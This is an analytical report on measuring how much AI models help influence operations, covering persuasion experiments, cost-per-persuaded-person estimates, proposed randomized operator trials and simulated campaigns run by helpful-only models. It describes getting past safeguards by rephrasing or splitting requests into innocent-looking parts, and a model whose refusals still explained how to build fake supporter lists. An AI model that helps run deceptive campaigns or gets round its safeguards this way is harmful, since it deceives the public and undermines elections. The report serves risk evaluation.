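In a much longer field experiment during the 2024 US election, described in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. Incerti and colleagues describe the effects on political attitudes as substantial. People who follow an entertaining account for months may come to trust it, whereas most of the Russian posts in 2016 reached people through someone else's retweet. This suggests that an operator might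 do better to build a few likeable personas than to post thousands of comments. But the researchers recruited people to follow the creators, and an operator would have to attract followers without that help.

### Adding up persuasion item by item

Researchers can estimate a campaign's effect indirectly when nobody can follow its audience. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) does this for links about COVID-19 vaccines during the first three months of the American vaccine rollout in 2021. The paper doesn't study an influence operation, but its method would work for one if a platform supplied the exposure counts.

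They began with experiments on a total of 18,725 people, testing how headlines from 130 stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated. Other participants rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), only one quality reliably predicted a headline's effect, which was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harms people's health. The researchers used this relationship, with the help of crowdsourced ratings and machine learning, to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that many Facebook users had seen. Finally, they multiplied each link's predicted effect by its views and added up the results:

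effect per user = (effect₁ × views₁ + effect₂ × views₂ + …) / number of users

Links that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more harm per view than unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links, or 0.3%. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research, flagged links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while the unflagged links lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

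Many of the unflagged stories came from respected news outlets and were factually accurate. The most viewed was a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination. According to the text, the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media probably saw only the headline. The article had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined.

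The numbers for flagged links are at least consistent with each other. Spread over about 233 million American users, 8.7 million views average 0.037 per user. Dividing the effect of 0.05 points by 0.037 gives 1.3 points per view, close to the 1.5-point drop in intentions that false claims caused in the experiments.

The accuracy of the totals depends on how well the experiments represent Facebook. If a headline in a busy feed has only a tenth of its experimental effect, both totals are ten times too large. The ratio of 46 would stay the same if the effect shrank equally for both kinds of link, but it might not. People might dismiss an obscure website more quickly in their own feed than in a survey, which would make the true ratio larger. But somebody who has already seen ten stories about deaths after vaccination may learn little from another, in which case adding up every view would exaggerate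 the effect of the common, unflagged stories.

Flagged links may also have had few views because Facebook or its fact-checkers acted against them. Their small total would then be partly a result of moderation, and weaker evidence of how far such links would spread without it.

Allen and colleagues first measured which headlines changed people's minds, then looked for a rating that predicted the effect, rather than assuming that highly rated headlines would be persuasive. This makes ratings of text more useful than they were in the studies of judged persuasiveness. An evaluator of propaganda could use the same method, but would have to repeat the experiments for each topic, since a rating for "suggests the vaccine is harmful" can't be used to score an article about a pipeline.

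The finding also weakens the case for using falsehood as a measure of danger. In *Essays on Understanding and Combating Misinformation at Scale*, Allen (2024) recommends scrutinizing accurate but misleading content from mainstream sources. But AI would not necessarily make an operator's version of such content more influential. The *Tribune* article's impact came from its enormous audience, and a covert account that shared the same headline with 57 people would have had almost no impact.

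### From a survey effect to a field effect

Forecasts of influence depend on how much of an experimental effect remains outside the laboratory, which is hard to measure. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimates this share by asking experts. It distinguishes receiving a message from accepting it, and argues that most experiments on AI persuasion study only acceptance.

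In the first of two experiments, 5,198 people watched a video or talked to a chatbot. A three-minute video of a teacher and a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet each raised support for cheaper college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 points. About 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. The researchers then asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's survey effect would remain if the video ran as a YouTube advert that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

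The cost of persuading one person is

cost per exposure / (survey effect × share that survives)

For the advert, the researchers used the lasting effect of 5 points and the lowest answer, 1%. Campaign practitioners put the price at $50 per thousand showings, or 5 cents each, so the result is

$0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01) = $100

Adverts on Meta's platforms invited people to have a conversation with the chatbot. The adverts cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations, or $3.68 per conversation including computing. Assuming these conversations had the full 5-point effect, each persuaded person cost $74. Offering people a dollar to take part lowered this to $53, and recruiting them from the survey platform Prolific lowered it to $48.

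The chatbot looks cheaper because the calculation discounts the advert by 99% but doesn't discount the chatbot. The next table applies the same discount to both, using the Meta adverts without payment.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video advert: cost per person persuaded | Chatbot: cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $7,360 |
| 14% | $7.14 | $526 |
| 60% | $1.67 | $123 |
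| 100% | $1.00 | $74 |

On equal terms, the advert is about 74 times cheaper. That comparison may be unfair to the chatbot, because $3.68 pays to reach a person who has typed at least one message, while an advert may play to someone who isn't watching. But to match the advert's $100, the chatbot would have to retain 74% of its survey effect. The researchers acknowledge the uneven assumptions. In their transcripts, people recruited from Prolific also seemed more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than those who came through Meta.

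The $100 figure is also uncertain. Google's price range for such adverts was $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand showings, which would lower the cost to between $5 and $16 even if only 1% of the effect survived. A "persuaded voter" is someone who now supports a policy, and the experiments did not test whether that person would vote differently.

The paper measured exposure as well as asking experts to estimate it. Of 8,253 people who saw the adverts offering payment, 73 (fewer than 1%) exchanged at least two messages with the chatbot. At that rate, showing the adverts to 130 million Americans would produce 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 people, if the full effect held. Prolific had only about 110,000 active American users, enough to yield 5,500 persuaded people. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 at the 1% rate, or 294,000 at the experts'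 median estimate of 14%.

The firm behind the *Courier* would probably do worse with a chatbot than the researchers did. The researchers advertised in a university's name, and they note that people respond more readily to universities than to other sponsors.

No advert is needed to reach people who already use chatbots, but *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used one for information about the 2026 election. It also describes an analysis of chatbot records in which political questions made up 5% to 18% of the total. Users asked for facts, such as the election date, much more often than for advice on how to vote.

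### Two models, two audiences

An illustrative calculation shows how the score, the audience and the discount combine. Suppose that in a laboratory, articles by model A change the minds of 2 readers in 100, and articles by model B change the minds of 3 in 100. A tenth of the effect survives in the field. The number of people persuaded is then

readers × laboratory rate × share that survives

Fish Food's least-viewed and most-viewed tweets, with 57 and more than 150,000 views, supply realistic audience sizes. Counting each view as one reader gives these results:

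| Readers | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.11 people | 0.17 people | 0.06 people |
| 150,000 | 300 people | 450 people | 150 people |

Model B is 50% more persuasive in both rows. With the small audience, the operator would have to publish about 18 articles for model B to persuade one more person than model A, on average. With the large audience, a single article from model B persuades 150 more people. The benefit of a better score is proportional to reach, and an operator with model A and the large audience persuades far more people than one with model B and the small audience.

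The proportion is also a reason to test, because a developer's model may serve many operators at once. If 200 operations each reached 150,000 readers, switching them all from A to B would persuade 30,000 more people, though only 150 per operation.

The totals are sensitive to the other assumptions, as the next table shows for 150,000 views.

| Assumption | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the effect survives | 30 | 45 |
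| 14% survives | 420 | 630 |
| 60% survives | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| 10% survives, counted five weeks later | 115 | 173 |
| 10% survives, but the views come from 10,000 people and only the first view counts | 20 | 30 |
| 10% survives for A and 6% for B | 300 | 270 |

The experts' range of 1% to 60% alone changes the forecast by a factor of 60. The five-week row uses the decline from 13 points to 5 in the immigration experiment, and that decline may not apply to other subjects.

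The row with 10,000 people reflects the concentration that Eady and colleagues found. If 1% of those people account for 70% of the views, 100 people each see the content more than a thousand times. Most of those views presumably have no effect, especially if those 100 people already agree with the content.

Only the last row reverses the order of the models. Model A comes out ahead whenever B's surviving share is less than two thirds of A's. Model B could lose its advantage in the field if, for example, it persuades laboratory readers with long, detailed articles that people on social media don't finish. A laboratory study that makes everyone read to the end would not reveal this.

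These totals may include readers the campaign would have persuaded without a model, so they don't measure uplift. If freelancers would also have persuaded 2 readers in 100, or 300 in total, model A adds no readers and model B adds 150.

### Effects outside the sum

The sum counts everyone's opinion equally and counts only opinions. Some people's opinions have larger consequences, so an evaluator could give each exposure a weight, w, for what the person is able to do:

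weighted effect = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_N e_N

If a member of the planning committee were given 200,000 times the weight of an ordinary reader, an article that reached that member and 56 other people could matter more than one that reached 150,000 ordinary readers. There is no agreed way to choose these weights, and a survey of the general public would almost certainly miss the committee member.

Editors should also get large weights, because many views can depend on one newsroom's choice of words, as the *Tribune* headline shows. If a planted rumour leads an editor to choose a more alarming headline, the operation's own posts may account for very little of its effect. Bail and colleagues say they could not determine whether the Russian accounts influenced candidates or the media, or made some issues more prominent.

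Harassment can succeed without persuading anyone. A campaign of threats against a journalist or dissident only has to reach the victim. If the victim stops publishing, thousands of people lose a source of information, but surveys of their opinions would not detect the campaign's effect. The threats can also be crudely written, so a test of persuasive writing would be a poor guide to the harm.

Operations can also mobilize people who already agree, as AI did in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Bail and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that the Russian accounts got American activists to attend rallies.

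Distrust may be the largest omission, because it can spread to people who never saw the operation's content. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its greatest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to doubt the election result. Suppose five million people hear a news report about the *Courier*, and one in a thousand trusts local news less as a result. Those 5,000 people would be more than ten times the 450 whom model B persuaded with its largest audience.

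Bode and Groome report survey results in which election officials expressed concern that AI-generated content could undermine trust in elections, and say that officials regard trust as their most valuable asset. These results measure officials' concern rather than any loss of trust, and it would be hard to separate an operation's effect on trust from the effect of publicity about it. Journalists and companies that expose an operation have a reason to state its reach accurately, because exaggerating it could help the operator undermine trust.

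## Trials that compare operators with and without AI

A randomized trial can isolate what AI adds to an influence operation, which neither the Twitter studies nor DCWeekly's switch to AI can do. Researchers recruit people to act as operators, give some of them an AI model and the rest something else, and compare what they achieve.

### The quantity to estimate

Uplift in the full sense, U = E_model − E_alt, is a difference between two effects on the public. Measuring it would mean running real campaigns on people who haven't agreed to take part. A trial can instead measure an outcome that those effects depend on, such as the number of usable posts or the change of opinion in volunteer readers. Call this outcome Y. The trial then estimates

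uplift in Y = average Y with the tested model − average Y with the best alternative

for a stated kind of operator with a stated budget and deadline. Someone who has planned a campaign once can't plan it afresh with different tools, so researchers have to compare randomly assigned groups instead.

Published definitions of uplift differ on what AI use is compared with. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, quotes a definition that compares the model with "status quo tools" such as internet search. This definition is more useful because free language models are now part of the status quo. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that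 many capability thresholds don't specify whether the comparison group has AI help.

The group with the tested model should also keep every tool that the comparison group has, because a marketing firm that pays for a new chatbot can still use the free model already on its computers. If the tested model refuses a request, participants can switch to the free one, and the trial measures how much the refusal hinders them. The analysis should include everyone who got access to the tested model, even those who barely used it. Leaving them out would compare the most eager members of one group with everyone in the other.

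### Lessons from biology

Researchers have run trials like these on biological and chemical weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several of them. In a 2024 study with 15 teams playing attackers, teams with a language model and the web did not do significantly better than teams with only the web. In a 2026 study, AI made 57 novices 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks. The models, tasks and participants differed, so the two results don't show how fast uplift has grown.

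The trial most relevant to propaganda is a small pilot that tested practical work instead of written plans. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology lab. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. Over three days, each tried to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, the protein from which the body makes insulin. Those who failed could try again.

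| Stage | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one, first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed day two, first attempt | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed day three, first attempt | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test found the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Three people with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would still put at least three of the four successes in its group about 26% of the time. Experts helped volunteers who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap.

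The breakdown by day is more useful than the total. Most of the difference arose on day two, when volunteers had to grow the bacteria and trigger production of the protein. The last row shows that one person in each group passed every daily check but produced no detectable protein. Propaganda research can face the same problem, since an operator could publish hundreds of fluent posts that persuade nobody.

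Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend splitting the task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Their own pilot didn't do this, so only one person in the internet group reached day three on the first attempt. They also want a task that few people can complete without AI, which would rule out writing one social media post, because a trial can't detect a benefit from AI if people would have succeeded without it.

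They go further and argue that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies", because people and circumstances vary too much. They prefer detailed observations of how people use the model. *Principles and Guidelines* takes nearly the opposite position and sets a threshold of p < 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual one.

For influence operations, the stricter position is more convincing on outcomes that could affect a model's release. Researchers can count hundreds of posts per person in a trial, which is much more data than one success or failure in a laboratory. Observing participants still helps explain the result. In an early version of the Los Alamos study, ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press red buttons on machines that had none. Observers of a propaganda trial might find a similarly mundane problem, such as participants losing half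 a day because the model gave every invented resident the same hobbies.

### Operators, budget and deadline

A trial's participants should resemble the operator that its designers are worried about. Novices can stand in for a lone activist, and marketing professionals can stand in for the firm behind the *Coast Courier*. Former analysts who investigated influence operations for platforms or governments are probably the closest legal substitute for experienced state operators, because they know how accounts get caught.

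Researchers should randomize within each of these groups and report the results separately. Suppose a model adds 30 usable posts a day for novices and none for former analysts. The average of 15 describes neither group, and it would rise if the researchers happened to recruit more novices.

Every participant receives the same brief, on an invented local dispute, and works inside a closed system so that nothing reaches the public. They might have 40 hours over two weeks and $500 to spend on freelancers, pictures or computing. Without the money, participants couldn't hire a person, which may be the best alternative to using a model.

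The time limit can determine how much uplift a trial finds. People without AI may produce almost nothing in a day but might catch up with the AI group in three months. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest time limits as one way to make a task hard enough. The limit should still come from a plausible situation, such as the last two weeks before a referendum, because researchers could otherwise get almost any uplift they wanted by changing it.

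Four groups, or arms, would separate the effects of the model from those of its safeguards:

- No language model: web search, ordinary software and the $500. The researchers have to decide whether to allow machine translation, which operators used long before chatbots.
- Open-weight model: the same tools plus the best open-weight model for the job.
- Tested model with safeguards: all of those tools plus the version that the public gets.
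- Tested model without safeguards: all of those tools plus a helpful-only version.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists an earlier trial that tested both versions of a model. In this three-arm trial from 2024, Anthropic gave 30 experts Claude 3 either with its harmlessness training or in a helpful-only form, and found no significant uplift.

The arm with safeguards needs people who can spend days rewording their requests, because a test of single prompts may overstate the protection. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports that, in election-related tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.67% of single harmful prompts but responded appropriately in only 90% of longer conversations. In one case, a user kept rephrasing a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept declining, but its refusals described how someone could put such a list together.

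### Why the open-weight arm decides the result

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how many usable posts an hour marketers might produce in each arm.

| Arm | Usable posts per hour | Gain over no language model | Gain over open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 12 | – | – |
| Open-weight model | 58 | 46 | – |
| Tested model with safeguards | 57 | 45 | −1 |
| Tested model without safeguards | 61 | 49 | 3 |

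A trial with only the first and last arms would show that the tested model multiplies output by five. Compared with the open-weight model, it increases output by 5%. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures the difference this model would make to an operator who can already download another. The safeguards reduced participants' output by four posts an hour, to about what it would have been without the tested model.

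Researchers should therefore choose the open-weight model as carefully as the model they are testing. Almost any commercial model could look dangerous if the comparison group gets a weak open-weight model, or a good one with poor instructions. Researchers should run a pilot to find which open-weight model works best for the task, and give participants in every arm equal training and technical help. They should also allow the use of a version of the open-weight model without its safety training.

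Participants in this arm already have a good open-weight model, so they also have less reason to cheat, although some might still prefer the commercial one. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that people in a control group may secretly use AI, and a ban is hard to enforce for two weeks when participants have chatbots on their phones. If 30% of the first arm cheated and reached 61 posts an hour, that arm's average would rise from 12 to about 27, and the apparent gain from the unrestricted model would fall from 49 to 34 posts an hour.

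The best objection to this comparison is that small gains compound. If each new model increases output by 5% over the best open-weight model, and an open-weight model soon catches up each time, output after ten rounds is 1.05¹⁰ = 1.63 times the original, though no single trial would have shown more than a 5% gain. Researchers could detect the cumulative increase by also comparing against the same older open-weight model in every trial. A developer deciding on one release could omit the arm without a language model, but a government interested in the total effect of AI on propaganda needs it too.

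### Outcomes at each step

| Step | Outcome | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Usable posts and articles per hour of work | Editors who don't know which arm produced them |
| Language | Share of texts that pass as a local's writing | Native speakers, who also see real local texts |
| Placement | Share of accounts that investigators fail to flag | Former platform investigators, on a closed test site |
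| Opinion change | Measured persuasion per reader | Consenting readers, randomly assigned to texts |

Measurements of usable output per hour would replace the figures that Musser had to borrow from studies of programmers. The hours should include time spent on prompts, discarded drafts and refusals. Editors need a fixed definition of "usable", because *Principles and Guidelines* warns that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or length.

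For the language outcome, participants work in a language they don't speak well. Raters should see genuine local texts mixed in with the trial's output, because they may reject some of those too. If they accept 80% of the texts by real locals and 76% of the participants' texts, there is little room for improvement.

Trials that measure how many fake accounts survive detection also need to report how many genuine accounts the investigators flag by mistake, since investigators who flag every account will catch all the fake ones. Survival also depends on who is investigating. A platform's automated systems might catch accounts that a volunteer misses in an afternoon of checking, because those systems use device and network data that a test site can only imitate.

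Opinion change is the most expensive outcome, because it requires two samples, one of operators and one of readers. Suppose each of n operators in an arm produces texts for m different readers. For the difference between two arms, the smallest effect that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × √(2 × (s_o² / n + s_r² / (n × m)))

where s_o is how much operators differ in true persuasiveness and s_r is how much readers' answers vary. With 50 operators per arm, 200 readers each, s_o = 1 point and s_r = 25 points, the result is 1.1 points on a 100-point scale. That already takes 20,000 readers. Doubling the number of readers lowers it to 0.9 points, and even with unlimited readers it would stay at about 0.6, because 50 operators per arm are too few to average out differences in talent.

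A persuasion test could detect a model that helps operators write much more convincing articles, but would miss the small improvements that separate most recent models. If the budget is tight, it may be wiser to measure production, language and detection in every arm, but compare opinion change only between the open-weight model and the unrestricted one.

Researchers can test segments of a campaign separately or have participants run the whole campaign continuously. To test account management fairly as a segment, they could give everyone the same set of articles, so that poor writers don't start at a disadvantage. But the results would then exclude any benefit that good articles have for later steps. To measure both, researchers could have participants run the whole campaign first and then do the segments with standard materials.

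### Anthropic's simulated campaigns

Akbulut and colleagues at Google randomized the people whom a chatbot tried to persuade, but not the operators. Anthropic's test of autonomous influence campaigns comes closer to an operator's work because it covers accounts and platform defences as well as writing, but it has no human operators. Instead, a helpful-only version of Claude runs a campaign over several simulated weeks on several imitation social networks. It can create or acquire accounts, post and track the results, while the simulation bans some of its accounts and limits how fast it can act.

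In one scenario, the model has to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other, inflame divisions between demographic groups. The model attempts each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels. Anthropic reports the median score, out of 32, at the hardest level.

Anthropic made the simulation harder in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The model must now get phone numbers and email addresses before it can open accounts, and the operator may change the campaign's objective partway through. The table combines scores from the July and September cards, which used the same method.

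| Helpful-only model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Anthropic interprets the scores using two tiers of ability. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally require several skilled people. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It can also build relationships, exploit trust, and change people's long-term beliefs without their noticing.

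In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 would still need "substantial human direction" and was well short of being able to run an operation alone. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored within the Tier 2 range. The two models were only 2.5 points apart in the scenario about divisions, so small changes to the scoring guide could affect whether a model crosses the Tier 2 threshold. They were 6 points apart in the other scenario. Anthropic called the September result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the scores were near the maximum, and both reasons seem sound.

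Anthropic's captions equate higher scores with greater potential uplift, but the table contains only Claude models, a problem that better simulated people would not solve. Mythos 5.1 would add little if the best open-weight model scored 28 on the same test, but could add a lot if that model scored 12. Running open-weight models through the simulation would cost far less than recruiting operators and would be a natural first step towards a trial.

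The tiers also measure autonomy, which is only one kind of help. The *Courier*'s three employees may be willing to supervise a model all day. A model that needs 30% human oversight but triples their output would miss Tier 2 and still give them most of what they want. The 10% limit makes more sense for someone working alone.

The fully trained versions of these models refused both scenarios, which had an obvious purpose. Human participants in the arm with safeguards could break the work into innocent-looking requests, as OpenAI's banned users did when they asked ChatGPT to polish their reports.

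### Cost, consent and short-lived results

To detect a difference of half a standard deviation in posts per hour, a trial needs about 107 people per arm at the stricter significance threshold of 0.005. A trial with four arms would therefore need 428 people. Paying each of them $30 an hour for 40 hours would cost about $514,000 for a single kind of operator. A leading AI company could afford that, but it is a lot for a university department. Testing only the open-weight model against the unrestricted one would halve the cost.

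Developers also don't need to repeat the trial for every release. In its assessments of catastrophic risks, Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would probably not change its conclusions. The same rule could work for propaganda if a cheap test first showed that the new model was no better at producing it than a model that had already been through a trial.

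An easier substitute is to ask people what they would have achieved without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from a science exercise of this kind. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model.

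These answers are guesses about work that nobody did. It is also unclear from the quoted results whether "without Claude Mythos 5.2" means without any AI or with the next best model. Researchers running a propaganda trial could ask people in the AI arms the same question and compare their guesses with what the other arms produced. If the guesses were accurate, later studies could use them instead of a control group.

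Ethical objections are harder to resolve with money. The trial would have people practise deception, and its materials could help real operators. Using an invented dispute and a closed system limits the immediate harm. Readers can consent to seeing persuasive texts from unnamed sources and learn afterwards who wrote them. This makes the trial less like a covert campaign, but it is better than deceiving people who never agreed to take part.

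The detection results would be the riskiest to publish, because full details of which accounts survived, and why, would help people evade a platform's detection. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details of chemical and biological tests out of their public reports but show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which would publish a statement about them. Under their standard, developers would also state which results would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent. Setting these criteria before the trial would stop a company from explaining away a result it didn't like.

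The volunteers won't be representative of professional propagandists. People who sign up for a university study have less at stake and may give up after a refusal that a professional would work around. Performance bonuses could help, although Romero-Severson and colleagues caution that payment may attract people who approach the task differently. Unrepresentative volunteers distort comparisons between arms less than absolute results, since all arms draw on the same volunteers. But if professionals already have good templates and contacts, the trial may overstate how much a model would help them, which is the main reason to include the former analysts.

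Trial results also become outdated quickly. According to *Section 8*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview completed 59.5% of the tasks in the voter scenario in April 2026. Anthropic introduced the harder version of that scenario on July 24, and Mythos 5.1 scored close to the maximum on it by September 1, less than six weeks later. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that a trial can take weeks to months, so developers may have replaced the tested model before the results are out. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends using the same version of the model throughout a trial, which keeps the comparison consistent but doesn't stop the results from becoming outdated.

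Romero-Severson and colleagues propose using large trials to find exactly where a model helps, then building cheap benchmarks for those points. If a trial found that AI helped marketers mostly with foreign-language replies and hardly at all with keeping accounts from being shut down, researchers could use a benchmark of such replies to track new models. Its scores would have a known relation to what operators achieved, which ratings of persuasiveness have never had. That relation could stop holding once models started doing the whole job themselves, so someone would have to run a smaller trial every year or so to check it.

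## Simulated platforms, field experiments and matching scores to incidents

In an operator trial, researchers can count the posts people produce and show some to volunteers, but nobody runs a campaign among ordinary users. To study what happens after posting, they can simulate a platform, experiment in people's real feeds, or compare models' test scores with the record of operations that used those models.

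### IO Factory's simulated campaigns

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates entire influence campaigns on an imitation social network built on OASIS, software in which language models act as a platform's users. Each main run has 10,000 "civilians", who have personas and follow one another. Active runs add 1,000 operator accounts and a manager, a model with no public account that monitors the campaign and privately guides the operators.

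The campaign has ten phases. The operators first study the population and draft narratives without posting anything. Then they set up accounts, publish, relay existing campaign material, join civilians' conversations and amplify the message. Near the end, the manager reviews progress and can return the campaign to an earlier phase.

A post changes a civilian's opinion only if it gets through these steps:

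1. An operator proposes the post, and the software checks that the current phase allows it.
2. The post goes up on the simulated network.
3. It appears in a civilian's feed or search results.
4. The civilian encounters it, and the software records an exposure.
5. A judge model rates its relevance, stance and persuasiveness, and states how confident it is.
6. A fixed formula turns the ratings into a change of opinion, which may be zero.

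The formula multiplies seven numbers:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition × update rate × direction × judge's confidence

Opinions run from 0 to 10. The repetition factor shrinks when a civilian sees the same post again, and the researchers choose the update rate. Suppose a civilian sees a *Coast Courier* article and the seven factors, in order, are 0.5, 0.4, 1, 1, 0.1, −1 and 0.8. The civilian's support for the pipeline then falls by 0.016. Raising the update rate from 0.1 to 0.2 would double the drop to 0.032.

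For each active run there is a matched baseline run with the same civilians, platform and formula, but no operators or manager. The difference between the two gives the campaign's effect, or lift:

lift = change in the active run − change in the baseline run

The sign is reversed if the campaign aims to lower an opinion. Olejnik and colleagues ran 13 matched pairs for each of two campaigns, one of which had two goals.

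| Goal | Lift (0–10 scale) | Exposures evaluated | Share that changed an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | about 495,000 | 29.3% |
| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | about 495,000 | 33.5% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | about 597,000 | 90.4% |

On a 100-point scale, these shifts would be 1.3, 1.3 and 3.4 points, all statistically significant (p < 0.001). But the 13 pairs differ only in their random starting conditions, so the test shows that the result repeats under the same assumptions. Doubling the update rate would roughly double the lift, and the p-values would be about as low.

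The simulated campaigns also had unusually good access to their audience. They had one operator account for every ten civilians, and about 49% of civilians had a recorded interaction involving an operator. In the 2016 Twitter data that Eady and colleagues studied, the median respondent received no Russian posts.

These runs compare a campaign with no campaign, which gives a simulated version of E_model but doesn't measure uplift, U. Estimating U would require a third run in which the operators used an older open-weight model or posts by human writers. The reported runs used Gemma 4 31B for everything, so the same model wrote the posts and judged how persuasive they were. To compare two operator models, researchers would have to change the operators' model and keep the civilians and judge the same.

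Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. They present the system as a way to make assumptions about a campaign explicit and test them. It works better for that purpose than a single persuasion score, because a researcher can see whether a campaign failed at visibility, exposure or opinion change.

### Checking simulated people against real ones

Most researchers who simulate societies with language models have done little to check their simulations against data. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a systematic review, found that the field had not dealt adequately with validation. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) cites reviews in which most studies judged simulations by whether they seemed believable, and nearly all reported a single run.

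In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) checked an OASIS simulation against a human experiment. They added news posts to the feeds of simulated Twitter users and recorded likes, comments, reposts and follows. In the human experiment, other researchers had nudged YouTube's recommendations towards news and recorded what people watched. The table shows the increase in news activity divided by the increase in news shown.

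| Audience | More news in the feed (points) | More news in the user's activity (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on YouTube | 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |
| Simulated users, two posts added | 4.93 | 6.55 | 1.33 |
| Simulated users, four posts added | 9.86 | 10.98 | 1.11 |

The ratios are close, which is encouraging evidence about the step from exposure to engagement. Some of the agreement may be chance, since watching a video and liking a tweet are different behaviours. The comparison also does not measure opinions.

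In the same simulation, moving two news posts to the top of the feed produced more than four times as much engagement as adding four posts at random positions. Without any intervention, 70% of the simulated users' reactions went to the first three posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, whereas the model receives all 40 posts as one long input. Li and colleagues caution that the size of the effect may come from how models process long inputs. A simulated influence operation's success could similarly depend on where its posts appear in the prompt.

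The most favourable evidence on opinions comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a *Nature* study led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar. GPT-4 simulated the participants in 70 American survey experiments, which had measured 469 effects on 119,330 people. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, even for studies that were not public when the model's training data ended. But they were systematically too large, about twice the real size according to Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology.

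This seems to conflict with models' near-chance results on the ChangeMyView replies. The results differ partly because each of those labels records one person's reaction, while each experiment averages over about 1,700 people. The archive also mixes treatments from many unrelated experiments, and some treatments worked far better than others, which makes them easier to rank. The correlations were lower in 15 megastudies, which test many treatments against one another. Choosing between two models' articles on the same pipeline is closer to a megastudy, and probably even harder.

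Campaigns also work through conversations among the audience. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) had 2,788 Americans discuss controversial topics in groups of four, then gave each person a simulated twin with the same background and starting opinion. The spread of private opinions within a group, measured as a standard deviation on a six-point scale, fell by 0.10 among the people. It fell by 0.34 among twins run on Llama 3.1 8B, because their opinions moved too readily toward those of whoever they were talking to. After further training on human discussions, the twins' spread fell by 0.06, slightly less than the people's.

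Simulated populations also tend to vary less than real ones, according to a review cited in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). A simulation with agreeable, similar civilians would exaggerate the effect of a campaign that relies on conversation. It would also lack the committed partisans who received most of the Russian posts in 2016. IO Factory limits these errors by letting conversation change opinions only through a formula, but what the civilians post and pass on still depends on language models.

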